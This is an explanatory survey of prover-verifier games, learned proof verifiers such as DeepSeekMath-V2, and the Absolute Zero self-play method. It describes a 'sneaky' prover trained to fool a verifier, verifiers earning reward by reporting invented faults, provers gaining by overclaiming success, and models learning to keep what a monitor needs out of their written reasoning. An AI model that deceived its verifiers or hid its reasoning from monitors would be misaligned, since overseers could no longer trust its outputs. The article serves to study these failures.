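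1. The researchers train the verifier, starting from the original small model. Its examples are solutions by the untrained prover and, from the second round on, by the provers of earlier rounds. Half of each prover's solutions are correct.
2. They train the prover with PPO, again from its original weights, against the new verifier. Each attempt gets the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
3. Solutions by the new prover, including the incorrect ones that fooled the verifier, join the examples for the next round.

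Nothing else carries over between rounds. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) explains that a successful trick from one round no longer convinces the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

Kirchner and colleagues fit the verifier's scores to pairs of solutions with the Bradley-Terry loss, as for a reward model, but an answer matcher determines which solution wins. A pair of wrong solutions has no winner and does not affect the ranking. A second term in the loss keeps the scores centred on zero. In preliminary experiments, an ordinary loss on single right-or-wrong labels was interchangeable with the pairwise loss, which they kept for engineering convenience.

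### What the theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealized version of their game, equilibrium and checkability come to the same thing. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, between 0 and 1, and let q be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it does not. The prover's reward r(v, q) must satisfy two conditions:

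r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards. Under Theorem 1, if the provers can implement any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, the verifier and the two provers are at a verifier-first equilibrium if and only if completeness and soundness hold.

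The core of the proof is that if the verifier gave some incorrect solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution, so the strategies would not be at equilibrium. Conversely, if the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones, its loss is zero and neither prover can raise its reward.

Real models do not meet these assumptions. A language model samples its solutions at random and can represent only some of the possible mappings. If no prover in training can find the most deceptive solution to a problem, the verifier never has to learn to reject it. Gradient training of neural networks is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues therefore treat completeness and soundness as matters of degree and measure them by experiment.

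### A reward that puts persuasion first

The reward that worked best also departs from the theorem. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtract the batch's mean verifier score from each solution's score. If the result, V′, is positive, the reward is +V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1 regardless of correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this signed relative convincingness.

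Suppose four solutions to one problem have scores of 3, 2.5, 0 and −1.5, with a mean of 1. (The trained verifier's scores are not confined to the range from 0 to 1.)

| Solution | Verifier score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 3 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| B, wrong | 2.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| C, right | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

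In the helpful role, solution C earns no more reward than D even though C is correct, which violates the theorem's first condition. If B had scored only 0.5 above the mean, its reward would have been −0.5, which is higher than C's.

An alternative reward, correctness-gated convincingness, follows the theorem more closely. A solution that fits the role earns its verifier score, and any other solution earns −2. In the helpful role, A would get 3, C would get 0, and B and D would get −2, so a correct solution always earns more than an incorrect one. Yet training with this reward worked less well. As verifiers improve, the sneaky prover should need more steps to fool each new one, but the number of steps fell between the first and third rounds and rose only from the fifth.

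Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under the alternative reward, which put correctness first, the two roles' solutions came to differ in style. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but only slowly learned to make them convincing. If helpful solutions are mostly right, sneaky ones are mostly wrong and the two look different, a verifier can do well by recognizing the style without checking any mathematics. This is the "tell" that Anil and colleagues had worried about. To test the idea, the OpenAI researchers trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. Under the alternative reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. Under the preferred reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance in the last. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the researchers may not have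 found the best settings for the alternative reward and did not show people the solutions it produced.

### Training for correctness alone

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover with PPO without a verifier, using a reward based on whether its final answer matched the correct one. Its accuracy rose well above that of the other provers. Its solutions also grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. After 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because solutions were reaching the maximum length.

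To measure legibility, the researchers hired 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds per solution to say whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each prover and wasn't told which judgements were correct. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. The contractors could reliably judge solutions from the original model, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained for correctness, especially on problems that model couldn't reliably solve. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions.

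Some of the extra errors in this test may come from length rather than confusing reasoning, because longer solutions take longer to read and contractors had a strict time limit. The instructions also told contractors to judge the whole solution, but the labels came from the final answer, so someone who rejected a right answer because its working made no sense would apparently count as mistaken.

### The size of the verifier

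The game worked only when the verifier was weaker than the prover but not too weak. The table compares verifiers by the computing power used to pretrain them.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and later verifiers were harder to fool |
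| Equal | The verifier didn't become harder to fool, and the prover was accurate but hard to read |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to a problem about the age of Shawna's father began with sentence after sentence about introducing useful notation and ended with the answer 385 dollars, when the correct answer was 45 years. A verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that when the two models are the same size, the sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes. They could not rule out that better training settings would make training work at either extreme of verifier size.

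### Verifiers that are harder to fool

Within the workable range, the sneaky prover needed more training steps each round to write convincing wrong solutions. This could have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover, so the researchers also trained separate attackers only to fool the verifier. They used three rewards: the preferred one, the correctness-first one and the raw verifier score. The attackers generally took longer to beat verifiers from later rounds. A verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute withstood all three kinds of attacker for 8,000 steps in every round after the starting one, while a verifier with 1/1,000 remained vulnerable to two of them until round 4.

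In another test, the verifier picked the best of up to 2,560 solutions. Exactly half of the solutions were correct, so a more accurate prover couldn't inflate the result. Later verifiers picked a correct solution more often.

These attacks leave many possible provers untried, and Kirchner and colleagues note that a fuller test would include attacks that exploit the verifier's internal workings. A learned verifier, unlike a hand-written one, can't guarantee soundness against every prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, which require this guarantee from a fixed, manually specified procedure that questions the model about each answer. This works only where someone can write the procedure. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) keeps the learned verifier but generalizes the game to other protocols, which Hammond and Adam-Day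 tested on validating code with language models.

### What people could check

The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and in less time as the rounds went on. By the end, they were as accurate on its solutions as on the original model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. The training used no human judgements of clarity, so writing for a small model had also made the solutions easier for people to judge.

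The sneaky prover's mistakes became smaller over successive rounds. An early solution to a question about selling lemonade rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". In round 3, the prover calculated how much two flatmates would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet if a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to 4 gallons instead of 3 and gave each share as $100 instead of $75. The rest of the solution is sound. GPT-4 also graded short passages from sneaky solutions. The average score rose from round to round while the worst passage still scored very low, which fits the pattern of isolated errors.

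People also judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy. Fatigue could explain the fall, whereas practice would have raised accuracy. The human results for the equal-sized verifier and for a version of the game that rewarded only the verifier's score also come from this pilot. That version made verifiers harder to fool, but people judged its solutions no more accurately in later rounds.

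OpenAI reports that the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy over the original model as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated it, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggest letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification.

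### A separate translator

Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for correct answers and then froze it. A translator read the problem and the solver's solution and rewrote the solution for the verifier. In the faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it was given the true answer so that it could avoid it.

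This needs a different definition of completeness. Kirchner's version requires a correct solution to every problem, which no translator can ensure if the solver makes mistakes. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct. They prove a matching theorem, which relies on similar idealizations: the players are at a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the new completeness and soundness hold.

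The solver and translator were both Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 held-out problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the second and third rows should be nearly equal, as they are. The gap between them and the ordinary game is less informative. Kim and Lee put the loss in OpenAI's experiment at 20 points (60 percent accuracy compared with 80), while their own version of the ordinary game lost about 35. They stopped that version at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game's prover could not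 reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the loss.

Kim and Lee did no human study, so it remains unclear whether the translations are easier to check. They report that the translator's output generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their samples shows that such output can still leave out a necessary step. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lends over two days, if it lends 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. By round 8, the faithful translator computes 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same two steps and answers 126, so a reader has to add the numbers to tell which answer is right. The rewards didn't require the translator to show the addition, because they depend on the final answer and the verifier's score, and the verifier may have learned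 to add the numbers itself.

### Does outcome training make reasoning harder to read?

R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese already suggested that training on outcome rewards can move a model's reasoning away from ordinary language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives a general reason to expect this. Training used to rely almost entirely on text that people had written or rated, which kept models close to ordinary language. Outcome rewards don't have this effect, so a model's reasoning may drift further as training relies on them more.

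The most direct test since OpenAI's found that the effect depends on the task. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, rewarding only the final answer. To measure what they call sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the model's reasoning and asked a stronger model to work it out from what remained, once with the original question and once without. They counted the reasoning as complete enough to stand on its own if the two answers agreed. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

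A second measure helps explain the result. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning short at each token and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. By the end of training, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference on 18 tasks, so the answer was in effect determined before the model began to write. On tasks where the reasoning scored low on both measures, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. When a model doesn't need the written steps, outcome training doesn't reward it for writing good ones. In geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and equations that it used. In problems that asked it to rearrange a matrix, its reasoning shrank to a vague plan while its accuracy improved.

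Two simple remedies improved sufficiency. On eight tasks where the reasoning had become nearly useless, fine-tuning on only 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised final sufficiency from under 0.1 to about 0.65, and even two to eight explanations raised it to between 0.45 and 0.5. Alternatively, adding sufficiency to the reward improved it without reducing accuracy. OpenAI's game did sacrifice some accuracy, but it trained for a stronger property than sufficiency. Reasoning can point clearly to a wrong answer and still be sufficient, and these experiments had no sneaky prover to test whether a reader would notice the error.

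Comparisons between finished models give mixed results. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weak models increasingly long portions of each piece and measured how often the weak models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the four most accurate, ranked first and third, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the best performers rank lowest. The models differ in much more than their use of outcome rewards, so the correlation can't show what those rewards did. The test also measures something slightly different from OpenAI's, because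 reasoning that helps a weak model finish a problem may still be hard for a person to check if it is long and repetitive.

Evidence about the most advanced models is more anecdotal, since outsiders rarely see their full reasoning. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has had unusual access to it. According to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese press report on a podcast interview, Schoen said that words such as "craft", "vantage" and "marinade" became much more frequent during training. Schoen estimated that they had roughly their normal English meaning only a third of the time, and thought this happened because nothing in training required the reasoning to stay in standard English.

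The problem may also affect the replies that users see. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that frontier models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences and verbs made from nouns, though models differ and the effect is smaller in essays. Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, quotes their explanation that training for mathematics, code and reasoning creates "a pressure for information density rather than successful communication". This explanation fits OpenAI's experiment, but counting constructions in the output of finished models can't separate the effects of outcome rewards from those of other changes in training.

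Readable reasoning can still mislead a reader about what the model is doing. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase OpenAI's models' ability to control what their written reasoning shows. A model with enough of this ability could write reasoning that is easy to follow but omits what a monitor needs to see.

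## DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained verifier for written proofs

OpenAI's prover-verifier game used an answer matcher to label each solution right or wrong, which works only for problems with a final answer. If a problem asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, every attempt ends with that statement, whether or not its argument is sound. Even when a contest problem asks for a number, the graders want a proof, and a model can reach the right number by wrong reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) add that models trained on final answers judge proofs poorly and often accept ones with obvious logical flaws.

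Lean can check a formal proof, but translating ordinary mathematical prose into Lean is difficult. DeepSeek instead trained a language model to grade proofs written in prose, then used its grades as the reward for training a prover.

### Expert scores and a loophole

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. One of its existing models wrote the proofs. That model's first attempts were short and error-prone, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs on three levels:

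- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It describes any faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier's reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

If the verifier gives a score of 1 to a proof, its reward is 0.5 when the experts scored that proof 0.5, and 0 when they scored it 0. The reward is also 0 if the verifier's response is in the wrong format.

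This reward depends only on the score. Suppose a proof by induction never establishes the base case, and the experts gave it 0. A verifier that misses this gap but reports a nonexistent error in the third line also gives the proof 0 and receives the full reward, even though its analysis would not help anyone repair the proof.

To close the loophole, DeepSeek had experts rate the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second verifier to predict those ratings. This meta-verifier gives 0 if none of the reported faults is real and 0.5 if only some are. It gives 1 if they are all real, the analysis describes them accurately and the score fits them. Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, because the analysis shows where to look. The first verifier's reward then became

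R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 for a correctly formatted response and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. In the induction example, the invented error now earns 0, while pointing out the missing base case earns 1.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, both averages come from the meta-verifier's ratings, which the verifier had just been trained to raise. Part of the gain could therefore be over-optimization of the kind that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models.

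The meta-verifier also ignores faults that an analysis misses. It is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. This does little harm while experts supply the scores, because R_score penalizes the verifier for passing a flawed proof.

### A reward for admitting mistakes

DeepSeek could have rewarded the prover with the verifier's score and nothing else. But when the researchers asked the prover to write a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by a self-evaluation in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

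R = R_format × (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, s′ is now the score the prover gives its own proof, and R_meta is the rating of the self-evaluation.

Suppose a proof has a small gap and the verifier scores it 0.5. If the prover's self-evaluation lists no faults and scores the proof 1, that score is off by 0.5. R_meta can still be 1, because the self-evaluation lists no nonexistent faults. The reward is then 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50. If the self-evaluation describes the gap and scores the proof 0.5, the reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. The table gives the rewards for all three levels, assuming that every fault listed is real.

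| Verifier's score | Prover claims a perfect proof | Prover gives the same score as the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repairing the gap before answering raises the reward from 0.62 to 1, so the prover gains most by finding and fixing the faults in its own proof.

A prover can maximize its expected reward by claiming success even when it is unsure of its proof. Suppose the proof is either perfect, with probability p, or worthless. Claiming that it is perfect earns p on average, while scoring it 0 earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), provided the prover can name a real fault when there is one. The claim of a perfect proof therefore earns more whenever p is above one half.

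A system can perform well without the self-evaluation term. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a prover at NVIDIA with a similar reward, but gave the proof score a weight of 1 and the self-evaluation term a weight of 0. Their system, which used that prover alongside two related models, reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

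### Labels without people

DeepSeek trained the two roles in rounds, using GRPO. In each round it first trained the verifier, then started the prover from the verifier's weights and trained it on the verifier's scores. As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. At first, DeepSeek showed the experts several of the verifier's analyses to speed up their work. It then automated the labelling:

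1. The verifier analyses each new proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier examines each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these examinations confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes its label. If no analysis contains a valid fault, the label is 1. In any other case, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to experts.

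For example, suppose five of eight analyses give a proof a score of 1, two give it 0.5 and one gives it 0, and k is 1. If the meta-verifier confirms the analysis that gave 0, the label is 0, even though most analyses gave the proof a 1. If it rejects all three analyses that scored the proof below 1, the label is 1. If it rejects the analysis that gave 0 but confirms one that gave 0.5, the proof gets no automatic label.

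Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* for letting a minority of checks reject a proof. Most checks miss a subtle flaw, so a majority vote misses it too. In their experiments, majority voting barely helped, while rejecting a proof if any check found a flaw worked better as the number of checks grew. Their best method checks the whole proof, then halves, then quarters. With at most seven checks per proof, it raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 score from 0.780 to 0.849 on 300 graded olympiad solutions. Like the F1 score on ProcessBench, balanced F1 combines accuracy on valid proofs with accuracy on invalid ones.

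A rule this strict works only if the errors the verifier reports are usually real. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had passed but the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B had rejected. The model's objections were nonsense in 18 cases. When GPT-5 did the rejecting, only 2 of 20 objections were nonsense, and 9 identified critical errors that the human graders had missed. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to screen out nonsense objections.

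In DeepSeek's last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but give no figure.

### The contest results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a large search in which the final prover both wrote and checked the proofs. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses. In every later round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote one revised proof from each proof-analysis pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof is also analysed 64 times, a problem that uses all 16 rounds takes about 8,300 proofs and 530,000 analyses.

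DeepSeek does not report how much compute its search used. As a rough guide, NVIDIA's smaller search on the six IMO 2026 problems generated 2.31 billion tokens and took about 4,800 GPU-hours.

Experts assigned DeepSeek's contest scores, but DeepSeek's own verifier produced two of its other results. The CMO is the China Mathematical Olympiad, and the Putnam is a North American competition for undergraduates.

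| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of the points | Experts |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and one partly solved, 73.8% of the points | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
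| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Proofs improved with up to eight successive attempts | Its own verifier |

The best human score on the Putnam that year was 90. The IMO and CMO results are at gold-medal level, but these are unofficial scores given by DeepSeek's experts after the event. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already reached gold level at IMO 2025 with systems that also wrote in prose. DeepSeek published its training method and released its model.

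The results that DeepSeek's own verifier graded are weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to score well with that line of verifiers, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not, so the comparison on the 91 problems favours DeepSeekMath-V2. In the shortlist test, the verifier gave high scores to the proofs that the prover had picked as its best. This shows that the two agree, but they started from the same weights and may make the same mistakes.

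### What anchors the loop

Once the human labels stop, nothing outside the training loop checks the models' judgments. The earlier expert scores and ratings still influence training, but only through their effect on the models' weights. Experts grade the contest proofs only to test the finished system.

The automatic labels are also better protected against invented faults than missed ones, because the meta-verifier checks reported faults before they can lower a label but doesn't look for faults the analyses missed. If each analysis independently has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, all 64 will miss it about 0.1 percent of the time. But extra analyses don't help if the model can't recognize the flaw at all. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept others like it. OpenAI's game used a sneaky prover to search for such flaws, and DeepSeek's system has no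 equivalent.

The contest results suggest that this had not done serious damage by the end of training. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and the experts agreed that they were correct. On the other problems, the prover usually identified the real faults in its own work. But the three contests have only 24 problems in total, so a blind spot could easily go unnoticed.

NVIDIA's system used a search modelled on DeepSeek's, and official IMO graders marked its proofs. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32. Moshkov and colleagues later had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the proofs, which also produced a score of about 32. Both estimates gave too much credit on the same two problems, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to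 a blind spot shared by model-based verifiers.

The system still accepted some incorrect proofs even though it required full marks in all 16 judgements, eight from each of two models. In an audit of 300 proofs, this rule accepted 1.1 percent of the incorrect ones and rejected 81.3 percent of the correct ones. The researchers tolerated so many false rejections because a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, whereas a wrongly accepted one can end the search. Lowering the requirement to 14 of 16 raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17 percent. One proof that passed unanimously relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and its conclusion had an explicit counterexample. The jury of commercial models decided which proofs in the audit were correct, so these figures don't include errors that the jury also missed.

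### Other sources of labels

Several groups trained proof verifiers in 2026, using different sources of ground truth. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, still relied on experts. Their benchmark contains 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, with expert analyses of the errors. They chose proofs that a model judged inconsistently, so the scores are lower than they would be on ordinary proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9 percent of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4 percent and rejected only 37.9 percent. When a rejection counted only if the analysis also matched the experts', GPT-5.5's rejection rate fell to 55.1 percent. Test scores are therefore inflated by the same loophole that DeepSeek found in training, where a verifier gets credit for rejecting a proof for the wrong reasons.

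Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. Rewarding the analysis as well as the verdict raised its rejection rate for invalid proofs from 67.3 to 72.1 percent and hardly changed its acceptance rate for valid ones. DeepSeek had found no such gain in accuracy from its meta-verifier. Kong and colleagues tested theirs on only 94 proofs. Adding repaired proofs to the training data and requiring eight unanimous checks had a larger effect. The final version reached a balanced F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

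*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on agreement between models to label proofs. Three models made five judgements of each proof, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five matched. People then audited a small sample from each batch and threw out 12 of the 30 batches. In the batches they kept, the labels matched human judgements 94.3 percent of the time on average. The audit took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand. Training on about 20,900 examples raised a 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on human-labelled proofs from 72.5 to 82.4 percent.

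Yang and colleagues rewarded the verifier only for a correct verdict, which it could reach about half the time by guessing between "correct" and "incorrect". Garbled or repetitive analyses therefore sometimes earned a reward, which made them more common, and training could collapse within 5 to 10 steps of their first appearance. The researchers prevented this by withholding the reward from analyses that another language model judged incoherent. Because that model checked only for coherence, a fluent analysis with invented faults could still earn full reward.

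*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label the steps of written proofs. A model writes each step twice, once in prose and once in Lean, without feedback from Lean. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The prose steps before the first failure are labeled "correct", and the rest "incorrect". A second model tries to separate mathematical errors from coding errors, and the researchers discard proofs that fail only because of the code. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotation. The verifier takes only the prose as input, both in training and in use.

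After training on these labels, a 4-billion-parameter model marked every step correctly in 74.7 percent of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2 percent. The same model trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 60.3 percent. The held-out proofs came from the same process as the training data, which favours the Lean labels, but training on the Lean labels also gave better results on three of four outside benchmarks. In practical use the gain was small. When the verifier chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for a random choice.

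Lean checks the formal step, and the corresponding sentence in the written proof can be sound even when the code fails. Claude Opus 5 audited the labels by judging flagged steps without seeing how they had been labeled. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound. The labels therefore rest partly on a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but a model still has to decide what each failure means.

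### From contest problems to open ones

DeepSeek's 2025 results were on contest problems that people had already solved. By late 2026, AI systems were proving new results. Quartz (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. OpenAI released Lean proofs of all ten, none of which used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

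In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Within a day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Graders have official solutions and marking schemes for contest problems, but not for new results on open problems. A verifier that works without a reference solution is therefore more useful for open problems, but the errors it misses are also harder to detect there.

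## Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own coding tasks

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and DeepSeekMath-V2 on fixed collections of problems. A model stops learning from a problem it solves every time, but a proposer can keep supplying new ones for a solver to attempt.

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, introduced this arrangement for agents in simple simulated worlds, such as a maze with a key, a door and a light switch. An agent called Alice sets a task by doing it. Another agent, Bob, must then either undo what Alice did or repeat it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

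Bob: −γ · t_B

Alice: γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps that were left when Alice stopped. With a limit of 30 steps, a 5-step task that Bob fails earns Alice 25 − 5 = 20 (times γ), while a 12-step task that Bob fails earns only 18 − 12 = 6. Alice therefore does best with the simplest tasks that Bob can't yet do, and these get harder as Bob improves.

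### Three tasks from one program

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. One model is both proposer and solver, and all its tasks concern short Python programs. Each task comes from a triplet of a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The model writes the program and the input, and a code executor runs the program to get the output. The stored answer is therefore correct even when the proposer doesn't know it.

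This program is a shortened version of one in the paper. It sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies the smallest by n, the next by n − 1 and so on, and adds up the results.

```
def f(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    return sum(s[i] * (n - i) for i in range(n))
```

For the input [1, 2, 2, 3], the output is 4 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 17. Hiding different parts of the triplet gives three types of task.

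| Task type | The solver sees | The solver must give | The executor checks that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [1, 2, 2, 3] | The output, 17 | The answer equals the stored output |
| Abduction | The program and the output 20 | An input that produces 20 | Running the program on that input returns 20 |
| Induction | Pairs such as [1, 2, 3, 4] → 20 and [5] → 5, with a short message | A program | The new program gives the right output for every pair, including hidden ones |

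In abduction, any input that produces the given output is correct. The proposer may have used [1, 2, 3, 4], but [4, 3, 2, 1] also gives 20, and so does [20], because the program returns the only number in a one-item list unchanged.

For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes ten inputs for it and a message to help the solver. The solver sees half of the input-output pairs. Hiding the other half makes it harder to pass with a program that only lists the known answers. In the paper's example, the message states the whole rule, so the task is close to ordinary programming from a description.

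In its response to that example, the solver worked some of the sums wrongly, suggested that the given outputs contained an error and "corrected" the output for [1, 2, 2, 3] to 13. It then wrote a program that correctly returns 17 for that input. The executor tests only the program, so the solver received no penalty for its faulty reasoning.

### Which tasks enter the pool

A proposed program must pass three checks:

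1. It runs on the proposed input without an error and returns something.
2. It doesn't use any module on a list of forbidden ones. The list covers modules that could harm the host system and modules for random numbers, dates and times.
3. It returns the same output when the executor runs it a second time.

The third check matters because a program whose output varies has no single right answer. Two runs can't rule out such variation, since a program that returned one of two values at random would pass half the time. Excluding these programs therefore depends largely on the ban on the random-number module. Together the checks form a task gate, the rule that decides which proposed problems enter the training pool. Other researchers have since studied how much self-play depends on such a gate.

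The gate doesn't test whether a task is useful, or even whether it is a real puzzle. Some programs contained global variables that gave away the answer. Zhao and colleagues tried removing these variables, but performance fell, so they left them in. Performance also dropped significantly when they deleted comments from the programs. They suspect that the proposer's comments had served as hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

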